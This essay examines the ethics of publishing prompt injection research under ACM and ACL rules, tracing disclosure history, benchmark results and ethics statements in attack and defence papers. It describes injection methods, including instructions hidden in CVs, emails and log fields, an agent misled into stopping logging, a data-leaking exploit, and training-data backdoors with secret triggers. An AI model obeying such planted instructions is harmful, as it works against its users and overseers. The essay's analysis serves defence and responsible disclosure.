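# The ethics of publishing prompt injection attacks: professional codes, disclosure and the release of attack data

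## Prompt injection, attack research and what a paper can release

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a language model's input so that the model follows them instead of those of its user or developer. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies also build them into agents, which read email, browse the web and run software on a person's behalf. Researchers study prompt injection by attacking these systems, and their papers often come with the attacks, the code that generates them and the test data. Anyone can download that material, including people who mean to misuse it. Professional codes give general guidance on whether authors should publish it, in what form and after what warning to the vendor, but researchers disagree on these questions.

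### How an injection works

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise the minutes of a meeting. The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the worker's request and the minutes as one run of text. The minutes contain a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to finish its answer with the name of a fruit. If the summary ends with "mango", which the worker didn't ask for, the injection has worked.

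In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instruction arrives through content the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a document. Greshake and colleagues described it in 2023. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the application, as when someone tells a company's translation bot to do something other than translate.

Both forms work for the same reason. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Databases once had a similar-looking weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the field's contents separately, so that the database never interprets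 them as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate.

An injection has two parts that come apart easily. The payload is the instruction that the attacker wants carried out: name a fruit, approve the candidate, forward the inbox. The method is whatever gets the payload obeyed, such as its wording, its position or its resemblance to text the model trusts. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, held the payload fixed and varied the method. Selvi asked the model GPT-3 for the same harmless phrase in six different wordings, inside a translation task. Four wordings produced the phrase, and GPT-3 simply translated the other two into French. (Selvi uses "payload" for the whole injected text, as many security writers do; the narrower sense is more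 useful here.)

A later experiment shows how much an attack's success depends on the method. *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, the developer Simon Willison's running log of the subject, describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on attack texts that imitate the style of a model's own reasoning. When the researchers reworded the texts to remove the resemblance, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, though a human reader would take the two versions to mean the same thing.

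Payloads are easier to come up with than methods, because anyone can think of something harmful to ask for. Adrien Merveille of the security firm Check Point described a case in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*. Attackers wrote an instruction into a free-text field of their web requests, and an agent reviewing a company's security logs read it and stopped recording their activity. The payload was one ordinary sentence. A researcher who publishes a good method with a silly payload has therefore published the part that is harder to come up with.

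A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection, although the press often confuses the two. It is an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as directions for making a drug. Users usually write jailbreaks themselves to get that content. An injection usually works against the user, and its payload need not ask for anything forbidden. Forwarding messages, for example, is a normal task for an email assistant, but it is harmful when the assistant does it on a stranger's instructions. Training a model to refuse bad requests does little to prevent this. In a conversation with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison discussed the common mistake of confusing moderation, which keeps a model from saying bad things, with security, which keeps attackers from making it leak private data or misuse its tools. The techniques overlap, since wording that works in a jailbreak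 can also be used to carry out an injection.

### Why defence papers contain attacks

Researchers who propose a defence have to attack it to get results they can report. Most do so on a benchmark, a fixed set of tests and scoring rules for comparing attacks or defences. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

A benchmark might contain 100 documents, each carrying an instruction to name a fruit. Without the defence, the model names the fruit in 62 of its summaries, an attack success rate of 62%. With the defence on, it names the fruit in 8 summaries of the same documents, a rate of 8%. The defence has lowered the rate by 54 percentage points, which is a relative reduction of about 87%. With only 100 trials, the 8% is a rough estimate, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%. A sensible benchmark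 also checks that the summaries are still good, because an assistant that refused to summarise anything would get the best possible attack success rate, 0%.

Real figures are similar. In *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) tried 40 injected prompts on three freely available models, with a payload that only asked for a wrong label. The rate was 42.5% for BERT (17 of 40 prompts) and 67.5% for RoBERTa and ALBERT (27 of 40).

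If a paper reports only that 8% of attacks succeeded, readers cannot tell whether the defence works or the attacks were weak. The researchers might have tried only a few old phrases that any recent model would ignore. To find out, other researchers need the attacks or enough detail to rebuild them.

Developers also train agents on attacks, and the number of attacks can be a misleading measure of how useful they are. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger set of attacks from a red team (testers who play the attacker) may be one attack repeated many times. If so, ten thousand rewordings of a known method are less useful to a defender than a handful of new methods, which are also what an attacker would most want.

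### What authors can release

An artefact is anything that authors release with a paper besides its text, such as code, attack prompts, test data or trained models. The list below starts with the text and goes from least to most useful to an attacker.

1. A general description of the attack. Attackers learn that a weakness exists and roughly where it lies. For designers this can be enough to act on. David C's advice to keep powerful tools away from any model that processes strangers' email needs no more detail than this.

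2. Test data with harmless payloads, such as the documents that ask for a fruit. Defenders can measure their own systems and compare results with other people's. An attacker has to supply a payload, but each document already contains a method.

3. Attack code, which assembles injections or searches for ones that work. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, released a framework of this kind along with their finding that simple handcrafted inputs could divert GPT-3 from its task or make it reveal its instructions. With code, a defender can produce fresh tests for each new model instead of reusing old ones that the vendor may have trained against. An attacker can point the same code at a new target.

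4. Effective attack prompts, meaning the exact texts that succeeded, perhaps with a note of which models they beat. These let other researchers reproduce a paper's numbers and let vendors train against the specific texts. They are less use for building filters, since, as David C warned, an attacker can rephrase a blocked sentence in endless ways. An attacker with modest skill needs only to swap the payload and paste.

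5. A working exploit against a named product, complete from the planted text to the damage. Willison recorded one in July 2026, by Ayush Paul, that made Claude's web-reading tool give away a user's name, home city and employer. The vendor gets proof that the flaw is real and a way to test the repair, and makers of similar products can check their own. Until the repair arrives, an attacker has almost nothing left to do.

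This order applies on the day of release and can change afterwards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that it had already found Paul's flaw internally, and it has since fixed it, so that exploit is now mostly of historical interest. Attack code can remain useful after many such fixes. Readers can sometimes reconstruct an attack even when a paper withholds its artefacts. Branch and colleagues printed their injection template in the body of the paper, so any reader could fill in the blanks and rebuild the test set.

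### The first disclosure

That paper was part of the first known disclosure of prompt injection. Accounts differ on who made the flaw public. On 3 May 2022 Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety start-up, found that an instruction inside the text GPT-3 was classifying could override the developer's instructions. He wrote the same day to OpenAI, the company that made GPT-3. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples on 4 May and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May. Security researchers call this kind of private reporting coordinated vulnerability disclosure, or responsible disclosure.

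Four months later the vulnerability became public, partly through Preamble's own staff. On 5 September Branch and colleagues, one researcher from Tufts University and seven people from Preamble, posted their paper, which announced a major security vulnerability in the public version of GPT-3 and mentioned the report to OpenAI, but it drew little notice. On 11 September the data researcher Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, told to translate a text, obeyed an order inside the text and printed a taunt instead. The attack still worked after Goodside added warnings about such tricks to the developer's instructions. The next day Willison (2022) described the examples in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and gave the attack its name.

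In Selvi's account, the flaw stayed private until Goodside released it. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reported that the paper came first and credited Goodside with bringing the issue wide attention. The dates support Ars Technica, since the paper appeared six days before the tweets. But Goodside's tweets were the disclosure that mattered most in practice. On 15 September, Twitter users used the attack on a bot that posted cheerful remarks about remote work, making it repeat nonsense, reveal its instructions and issue a mock threat against the president. Hundreds of people joined in before the bot shut down.

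Preamble published its correspondence with OpenAI on 22 September. In a comment under a blog post by the security writer Schneier (2022), Cefalu said it did so because of the month's news coverage and because people were now using the attack in the wild. By then secrecy no longer protected anyone, but it is less clear what the earlier months of secrecy had achieved. Goodside's demonstration worked 131 days after Cefalu's first email, so OpenAI had not fixed the flaw. However, a quick fix was never likely, because the flaw comes from how language models process text.

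### The problem in 2026

Prompt injection remains unsolved. At a London security conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, gave much the same diagnosis as commentators had in 2022. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports Fogel as saying that models still take in the developer's instructions, the user's questions and retrieved content as a single sequence, with no reliable way to enforce which has authority. The consequences have grown because an injected agent can take actions, while an injected chatbot could only give a bad answer.

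However, attacks on the best models now fail far more often. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduced results from a benchmark of indirect injections. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

The gap between the success rates for one attempt and for fifteen helps show how useful a published attack could be to an attacker. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.031 and *k* = 15, that is about 38%, nearly twice the 20.0% that the testers measured for Sol. The most likely explanation is that some combinations of attack and situation work repeatedly while others never work. An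 attacker who knew which combinations worked would succeed much more often than the average suggests.

Attack success rates also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. With the later Opus 5, the rate for browser agents fell to zero across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder.

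A zero success rate on a fixed test does not prove that a system is safe, as the case of the coding agent Claude Code showed in August 2026. Anthropic announced that none of 720 attempts had succeeded against its newest models in an outside evaluation of the agent's automatic safety mode. Within three weeks, the researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on that mode which, by his count, worked 80% of the time. Willison first logged it as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's objection that the model had run a malicious file without ever following a planted instruction. The 720 failed attempts therefore remain evidence about injection, though that distinction does not help anyone whose machine ran the file.

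Experts differ on whether prompt injection can be fully prevented. Schneier calls prevention impossible in the general case. A reader replied under his post that the paper cited for this claim was about jailbreaks, and that a model built differently might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. David C comes close to Schneier's view, arguing that language models are "inherently confusable" and that developers can at best make attacks less likely or less damaging. Meanwhile, vendors fix particular vulnerabilities without fixing the whole class. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into new documents, which then spread them further. Måløy told Microsoft privately and, by Willison's account, the company had 144 days to work on a fix before the finding became public in July 2026, when no mitigation yet covered the full class of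 attack.

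## What the ACM Code of Ethics and the ACL's rules ask of authors

Researchers who defend how they published an attack often cite the rules of two professional bodies. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) covers all of computing and has about 100,000 members, according to *On the Ethics of Misapplying a Code of Ethics* (Wolf and Flick, 2024). The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is for people who work on computational problems involving human language, and its conferences publish many papers on language models. The ACM wrote its code of ethics in 2018, four years before the first known report of prompt injection, and the code has no rule on publishing attacks. The ACL adopted the same code, but since April 2025 it has also required authors to warn the developers at least 30 days before publishing a new attack.

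### The ACM Code

The ACM adopted its Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct on 22 June 2018, replacing its 1992 version (ACM, 2018). The 2018 version still appears to be current, since the ACM committee that recommends updates lists no revision among its recent activities and the ACL used that version for its 2026 conference.

The preamble describes the Code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Several principles may bear on one decision, with different weight, and the professional has to think them through while treating the public good as paramount. Some of the Code's duties favour releasing attack code and some don't, so an author can't look up the answer there.

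Principle 1.2 of the ACM Code, "Avoid harm", is the most relevant. It defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. When harm is an intentional part of a system, the people responsible must make sure it is ethically justified. When harm is unintended, they must undo or mitigate it as far as possible. In both cases they must minimise it. Someone who releases attack code usually foresees misuse without wanting it, which fits neither description well. If the author counts the misuse as unintended, Principle 1.2 requires mitigation afterwards but no justification beforehand. Mitigation is difficult because the author cannot recall code that others have already copied.

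Professionals must also follow generally accepted best practices, unless they have a compelling ethical reason to do otherwise. This clause brings the norms of other bodies into the Code. ACM sets out no procedure for coordinated disclosure, but security teams have one. CERT/CC's *Ethical Considerations*, a page of guidance on vulnerability disclosure, lists ACM's general principles as relevant. It also quotes the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which says that people who learn of a vulnerability have a duty to work with those affected to fix it, agree on a timetable and release enough detail for users to judge their risk. An author could reasonably conclude that Principle 1.2 requires a warning to the vendor. A sceptic could answer that this practice developed for bugs that vendors can patch, and that prompt injection has no generally accepted practice yet.

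Principle 1.2 ends with a duty to report signs of system risks that might result in harm. *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics* (Becker, 2018) reproduces an earlier draft that limited this duty to the workplace. ACM dropped the restriction, so the duty now also covers an outsider who finds a flaw in another company's product. But ACM warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", and asks professionals to assess the situation carefully before reporting.

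Other principles favour openness. Principle 1.3 requires full disclosure of a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties", which ACM doesn't define. For a flaw in a commercial assistant, they could be the vendor, the firms that build on its model or everyone who uses it. Principle 2.5 is equally vague about who must be told. It requires professionals to evaluate systems and their risks thoroughly, to take "extraordinary care" with machine learning, and to report to the appropriate parties anything that might result in major risk. Under Principle 2.7, professionals should share technical knowledge with the public, and vulnerabilities are among the important subjects it mentions. This makes it the most useful principle for an author who wants to publish, but a general description of an attack would satisfy it, so it gives little support for releasing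 the code as well.

Principle 2.8 allows researchers to access a system only if they reasonably believe that they have authorisation, or have a compelling belief that access serves the public good. Public access to a system does not amount to authorisation. A researcher who attacks an assistant through a personal account, using only files made for the test, probably meets this standard unless the vendor's terms forbid it. Planting an injection where strangers' assistants will read it is much harder to defend.

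Principle 2.9 applies mainly to people who design systems. They should make security a primary consideration and provide for patching and vulnerability reporting. This puts some of the burden on vendors, because a researcher can't easily warn a company that has no channel for warnings. ACM adds that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, it may be best not to implement the system. ACM presumably meant this for products, but attack code is also software whose misuse is predictable.

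Finally, Principle 2.3 requires professionals to obey the law and the policies of organisations they belong to, unless they have a compelling ethical justification for breaking them. They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept responsibility if they do break it. The Code therefore requires ACL members to follow the ACL's publication rules, with the same exception.

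ACM's booklet on the Code includes fictional case studies, and two resemble the decision about whether to release attack code. In one, Quinn, a medical researcher, has built a tool that links anonymised genetic, clinical and social media data. Quinn finds a bug and proposes to publish the source code so that others can check it. ACM advises against this, because anyone with the code could link the records and identify people, even if the team kept its own merged data private. It suggests giving reviewers the code on request and under restricted terms. Attack code is fairly similar, since it also lets strangers recreate what the authors held back. But a vendor can use published attack code to test a fix, whereas the people in Quinn's data would gain little from publication.

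The other case concerns a heart implant. An independent researcher shows a security conference that a second device nearby can force the implant to reset, and concludes, in consultation with the manufacturer's technical leaders, that the risk of harm is negligible. ACM praises the manufacturer for inviting vulnerability reports and for responding quickly. It passes no judgement on the researcher's decision to demonstrate the attack in public, and leaves open whether the manufacturer should have heard about it first. (Anyone with a case of their own can submit it to Ask an Ethicist, an advice column run by ACM's ethics committee.)

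### Becker's criticism of Principle 1.2

Becker, of the University of Toronto, argued that Principle 1.2 condones intentional harm too broadly. ACM did not distinguish intended from unintended harm until the third and last draft. According to a footnote, it added the distinction to make clear that the Code does not prohibit working in the defence industry. The draft required people to justify intended harm and minimise unintended harm, but not to minimise intended harm. Becker imagined a team that wants to end a war and can build either a bomb that disables electronics or a hydrogen bomb. Taken alone, the draft principle gave the team no reason to prefer the less destructive bomb.

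The adopted text requires professionals to minimise all harm, which deals with the bomb example. The change followed Becker's criticism of the draft on Twitter. Becker acknowledged the change but could not say what had caused it. Becker also sent ACM's ethics team a longer argument in July 2018 and reported getting no reply.

Two of the objections still apply to the final wording. One is that Principle 1.2 has no proportionality condition. Philosophers who permit an action with a harmful side effect usually require that the good it aims at outweigh the harm. Minimising harm does not guarantee this, because an author could remove the most dangerous prompts from a release and the release could still do more harm than good.

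The other objection is that Principle 1.2 lets the people responsible for a harm decide whether it is justified. Becker contrasted this with experiments on human participants, which need an ethics board's approval once the risk passes a threshold. This seems the more serious objection for attack research, because authors whose reputations gain from a widely used attack tool are poorly placed to judge whether it also benefits the public.

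Becker's claim that the Code contradicts itself is less convincing. Becker argued that Principle 2.3 tells members to challenge rules with an inadequate moral basis, and that Principle 1.2 is such a rule. But a code can invite challenges to its own rules without contradicting itself. Becker also relied on a draft of Principle 2.3 that mentioned harm people could mitigate by breaking a rule, and ACM left that wording out of the final version. A further complaint, that "generally accepted best practices" set a low standard, is still partly convincing. The final text allows professionals to depart from such practices for compelling ethical reasons, but does not ask them to improve on them.

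ACM comes closest to a reply in a classroom exercise in its booklet. A programmer called Pat is writing the guidance system for a bomb and thinks that rough targeting will do, because the blast is large and Principle 1.2 allows intentional harm. Students then search the rest of the Code for people and duties that Pat has overlooked. ACM's position is that nobody should read Principle 1.2 alone. Reading the whole Code would correct Pat, but it provides neither a test of proportionality nor an outside judge. ACL conferences do have outside judges, who review submitted papers for ethical problems.

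### The ACL's adoption of the Code

The ACL adopted the June 2018 text of the ACM Code of Ethics as its own code. It asks readers to take "ACM member" as "ACL member" and rewords Principle 4.2, on violations, to match. A paper that cites both codes is therefore citing essentially the same text.

ACL's *Code of Conduct* for the 2026 conference restates that ACL has adopted the ACM Code of Ethics and adds an anti-harassment policy. Everyone who registers agrees to both. The page has no rule on releasing attacks, so it gives no more support for a release than ACM's general principles do. The ACL addresses the risks of research mainly in its publication policy and in the questions it asks authors.

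### Thirty days' notice

*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) sets the rule on attacks. The ACL's executive approved the policy in June 2024, and the ACL may not apply it to works published before 25 April 2025. Papers that describe new methods of making a model behave in an unintended and potentially harmful way may appear at ACL venues only as part of coordinated disclosure. Authors must try to contact the developers and then wait at least 30 days before publishing the weakness anywhere, including in a preprint. Peer review can go on in the meantime. Authors must also record whom they contacted, how and when, and the date of any response.

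The first paper on prompt injection, which appeared four months after Cefalu's report to OpenAI, would have met this deadline easily.

Developers don't have to have fixed anything by the end of the 30 days. This is sensible for prompt injection, because making authors wait for a complete fix could delay papers indefinitely. However, a paper can comply fully and still be published while the attack works.

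The rule covers only a "specific and previously unpublished adversarial technique", so if a model behaves badly without one, there is no vulnerability to disclose. The rule therefore depends on novelty, which is a poor guide to danger. A team that turns a known method into a fast and reliable tool may not have to notify anyone, though its code could be more useful to attackers than a new method that rarely works. The policy also refers simply to "the technology developers". An injection that exploits the way all language models process text may work on the products of a dozen companies, and authors have to decide for themselves how many of those companies to notify.

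Cahill and colleagues count code and datasets as part of a work, so the waiting period applies to them as well as to the manuscript. After that, the disclosure rule doesn't limit what authors release or require them to release anything. The policy allows harmful material, such as hate speech or accounts of violence, only if it is legal in the United States, relevant, helpful to the exposition and preceded by a warning. This rule protects readers from upsetting content, so it doesn't cover a test set whose injections only request the name of a fruit, even if they work well. The policy also requires authors who say that code or data will be available to deliver it by publication, so anyone with doubts about releasing attack code should settle them before promising it in the paper.

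The ACL's current call for papers treats prompt injection as a form of misconduct. Some authors have hidden instructions in their papers to try to influence AI systems that process them. ACL Rolling Review, the system through which many ACL conferences receive submissions, may reject such papers without review.

### What the checklist and the reviewers ask

ACL Rolling Review requires authors to follow the Code and to complete its Responsible NLP checklist (NLP stands for natural language processing). A separate ethics section is optional.

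ACL Rolling Review's checklist requires authors to state whether they discussed the potential risks of their work. The guidance lists adversarial attacks as an example of a security risk and includes dual use among the issues to consider. It suggests mitigations such as restricting the release of models and publishing defences alongside attacks. Authors also answer questions about licences and whether they specified an intended use for the artefacts they created. They may answer "no" if they explain why, and a "no" is not in itself grounds for rejection, though a false or misleading answer can be. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the ACL's venues publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper, starting with EMNLP 2025.

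ACL's *Ethics FAQ* for its 2021 conference was more specific. It asked authors presenting applications what misuse was possible, what harm might follow, what could prevent it and what regulators should know. It also warned that papers that raised ethical issues without discussing them would probably be rejected. The FAQ and the checklist ask authors to discuss misuse but do not tell them what to release, so a paper can satisfy both by admitting that attackers could use its code and giving a reason for releasing it.

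Ethics reviewers could still object, but ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* asks them to look for substantial issues, meaning an increased risk of harm outside the current norms of the field. This standard is partly circular for attack papers, because if most authors release their attack code, a release falls within current norms and a reviewer has little to object to. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) also aims to reduce the number of papers sent for ethics review. It advises that neither a missing ethics section nor a dataset whose subject has dual-use potential is enough reason to flag a paper.

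Reviewers can still recommend that authors withhold artefacts. The guidelines include a sample review of a system that could reveal people's sexual orientation or gender identity. The reviewer sees no way to prevent the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release the model, data or code. The case for withholding attack code is less clear because defenders need it too.

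### Enforcement

Neither society can stop a researcher from putting attack code online. Wolf and Flick, the chair and vice chair of ACM's ethics committee, point out that the Code binds only ACM members. Computing has no licensing board, so a researcher who violates the Code can't lose a licence. Wolf and Flick discuss extending the Code to everyone who publishes in ACM's journals, which would at least reach more academics.

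A complaint to ACM must normally arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. After a preliminary inquiry, the chair of the ethics committee can recommend anything from a letter of admonishment to a ban on publishing with ACM or expulsion. If a contested case goes to the full Council, three-fourths of all its members must agree that a violation more likely than not occurred and that it warrants a sanction. ACM may announce the result but keeps the proceedings confidential, so outsiders have little chance to learn how it interprets Principle 1.2. Communications of the ACM described calls for more openness about violations of ACM's policies, and in June 2021 the Council set up a committee to consider the matter.

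The ACL has more leverage over authors because it can act before publication. At its 2025 conference, reviewers and editors flagged 262 papers for ethical concerns. Ethics reviewers examined 154 of them, attached conditions to 36 and rejected 10, according to ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*. Nine conferences from 2020 to 2026 reported how many papers they rejected on ethical grounds, for a total of 26, though a remark beside one entry suggests that two of these rejections did not happen. Rejection is rare, but conditions are fairly common. The figures do not show how many of the papers were about attacks.

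After publication, anyone can file a complaint. *Process for ACL Publication Ethics Review* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) gives the accused two weeks to respond. At least three committee members examine the evidence, and the accused can rebut their provisional decision before the ACL's executive votes on any sanction. The ACL can require a revision, ban the authors from submitting for one to five years or remove the paper from its archive, though removal would not delete copies of the attack that people had already downloaded. Authors who ignored the 30-day rule could face any of these sanctions, but the policy says only that undocumented disclosure "may be in breach".

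### A hypothetical release

Suppose three researchers find a new way to lay out a web page so that AI assistants follow instructions planted in it. They write code that turns any instruction into such a page. They use it to make 500 test pages, each containing an instruction to name a fruit. One commercial assistant follows the instruction on 60 of the pages, an attack success rate of 12%, and another does so on 45, or 9%. The researchers want to release the code and the pages with a paper at an ACL conference.

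Under the ACM principles, the researchers should notify the two vendors. Principle 1.2 requires professionals to report risks, and Principles 1.3 and 2.5 require disclosure to the appropriate parties, which surely include the companies able to reduce the danger. Under the ACL's rule, if the researchers write to both vendors on 1 March, they can submit the paper for review the next day, but they must keep the preprint, the code and the pages private until 31 March. Publishing the code on 10 March would break the rule even if the paper came out in summer.

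How to run the tests also raises little conflict. Under Principle 2.8, the researchers should use their own accounts and keep the pages on a private server. If they left all 500 pages on the open web, a stranger's assistant might read one and follow its instruction to name a fruit. The damage would be trivial, but the researchers would have interfered with someone else's system without permission.

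The principles conflict over whether to release the attack code. Principle 2.7 supports sharing knowledge of vulnerabilities, and under Principle 2.4 professionals should seek review by their peers, who could use the code to check the 12% figure. Principle 1.2 and the last sentence of Principle 2.9 weigh against release. The attack code accepts any instruction, so the harmless payload in the test pages doesn't limit what an attacker could do with it. ACM's advice to Quinn suggests a compromise in which the researchers give the attack code to people who ask for it and accept restrictions. The preamble's instruction to put the public good first doesn't settle the matter, because people on both sides believe they are following it.

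The 500 test pages raise a milder form of the same conflict. An attacker could learn the layout from a single page and replace the fruit with something worse. The other 499 are mostly useful for measurement. With 60 successes in 500 trials, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 15%. With 3 successes in 25 trials, the rate would still be 12%, but the interval would run from about 4% to 30%, too wide for a vendor to judge whether a repair has helped. So if the researchers publish the layout at all, they have little reason to hold back most of the pages, though they could still withhold the record of which 60 worked.

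The rules leave several practical questions open. Neither ACM nor the ACL explains how likely misuse has to be before it outweighs the benefits, or whether to subtract the harm that attackers could already do with older methods. If the researchers choose restricted release, they must decide who qualifies for access. If a vendor asks on 30 March for another 60 days, the researchers can refuse and still comply with the ACL's rule. Whether refusing would satisfy Principle 1.2 depends on what the vendor could do with the time. The researchers would have a strong reason to wait for a promising repair, but little reason to wait if the vendor had no plan.

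## The view that harmless test data adds no new risk

Some researchers argue that releasing their code and test data adds no risk, because the payloads are harmless and everything else was already public. They make this argument in a few lines of their papers' ethics statements, where researchers discuss the risks of their work and the norms they followed. Yulin Chen of the National University of Singapore, Haoran Li of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and co-authors included nearly the same statement in five papers between November 2024 and October 2025. A group led from Zhejiang University used a longer version in August 2026. Four of these six papers propose defences, and the other two propose attacks that beat defences that had stopped most earlier attacks.

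### Four defences and two attacks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques*, observed that attackers and defenders both want a model to ignore one instruction and follow another. Attackers had already found wordings that make a model ignore the user's request. The researchers placed similar wordings after the retrieved document and then repeated the user's request, so that the model ignored the injection instead. They tested five known attacks on 2,000 question-answering examples with three small open models, and the best version of the defence kept the attack success rate at or below 0.3%. Direct injection was harder to stop, with up to 11.5% of attacks succeeding.

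A few months later the group built a benchmark, described in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). Earlier test sets had used simple questions as payloads. To get closer to what real attackers want, the group had GPT-4o write instructions for phishing, advertising and propaganda, with placeholder web addresses where a criminal would put a real one, and planted them in two sets of 900 examples. Existing detectors did badly; Llama Guard, a safety-filtering model, caught at most 39% of the injected documents. A small detector the group trained averaged about 99% on one set, but a version trained on one kind of document wrongly flagged 12% of clean documents of the other kind.

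*Robustness via Referencing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reused that benchmark to test a defence that lets the model answer injected instructions and then deletes those answers. The software labels each line of the input, instructs the model to name the line whose instruction it is answering, and keeps only the answers that refer to the user's own line. With this defence, the highest attack success rate on the small models was 4% on one set and 7% on the other.

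*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, the Zhejiang group's defence. AEGIS checks whether a model's internal activity while reading a document looks like the pattern for an instruction or the pattern for ordinary information, and decides by a vote across several layers of the network. It classified more than 98% of examples correctly across eight types of attack, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

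*TopicAttack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the first of the attack papers, appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and at the ACL's EMNLP conference that November. Earlier injections had a weakness: they interrupted a document with an order on an unrelated subject. Chen, Li and colleagues designed an attack that leads up to the order gradually, so that it seems to belong there. They tested it on the two sets of 900 examples and on 510 more in which an agent harms its own user, for instance by transferring money. They reported success rates above 90% in most cases. On three small models with defences, the rate passed 90% in 14 of 24 combinations of model, defence and test set.

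The other attack needs more preparation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, combined injection with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour put into a model by tampering with its training data. The model works normally until a secret trigger appears in its input, then obeys the instruction the trigger marks. The researchers altered 2% of 100,000 training examples, then applied SecAlign, a training method that teaches models to prefer the user's instruction. In the phishing test, five older attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time against SecAlign, while the backdoor attack succeeded about 98% of the time.

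All six papers link to public code or promise it.

### How the wording changed

Each statement affirms the ACM Code and the ACL's code of conduct. Neither code settles whether to release an attack, so the argument depends on the aims and data that each statement goes on to describe.

| Paper | Stated aim | What the authors said about their data |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, November 2024 (defence) | To defend against prompt injection | They used existing benchmarks, so they add no new risks from unsafe samples |
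| Chen and colleagues, February 2025 (detection) | To study defences | They used existing datasets, and the instructions they wrote are "not harmful or poisonous", so they add no new risks |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2025 (defence) | Same words as in February | Same words as in February |
| Chen and colleagues, July 2025 (attack) | To study prompt injection attacks | They used public datasets, and there are no risks from unsafe or sensitive samples |
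| Chen and colleagues, October 2025 (attack) | To study backdoor-powered attacks | They built the benchmark from existing datasets with GPT-4o's help, and there are no risks from unsafe samples |
| Chen, Yin and colleagues, August 2026 (detection) | To make language models more secure | They used public benchmarks and release no new harmful datasets |

One sentence in the April 2025 statement describes how the benchmark and training data were constructed. That fits the February project, but the April defence needs no training and was tested on the existing benchmark. The error is harmless, but it suggests that nobody reconsidered the statement for the new paper.

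More importantly, the two attack papers claimed that there were no risks from unsafe data at all, whereas the defence papers had claimed only to add no *new* ones. The attack papers gave this stronger assurance even though their research was more dangerous.

Of the six teams, only Chen, Yin and colleagues acknowledged dual use, meaning that a system can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Their remedy was to encourage people to use the system responsibly. Even a short statement can offer more than that. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) also affirms the ACM Code, but it adds that its team checked the licences of their data sources. It also gives the case number under which a university ethics committee approved the work, so a sceptical reader could look up the approval.

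Five of the six statements come from overlapping teams, so the repetition is better evidence of one group's habits than of the field's.

### The case for the statement

The argument is brief but has merit. The documents in the 2024 defence paper came from existing test sets, and other people had already described the main attacks, some as early as 2022. The new part was a defence that a company could copy into its own product the same day. The marginal risk of the release, meaning the harm it made possible beyond what attackers could already do, must have been close to zero.

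Harmless payloads also limit the damage if a stranger's assistant reads a test file by accident. If the payload had asked for the contents of an inbox, the researchers would have attacked that stranger. A harmless test set also differs from a collection of requests for dangerous information, because an instruction to mention a shop doesn't teach anyone how to make a poison.

Withholding the two sets of 900 examples would also have drawbacks. Other researchers could not check the 4% and 7% figures, and a vendor choosing between defences could not compare them on the same test.

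These points make a good case for releasing test data that contains known attacks and mild payloads. But the same group used its benchmark to test a defence in April and to develop an attack in July, with equally harmless payloads both times.

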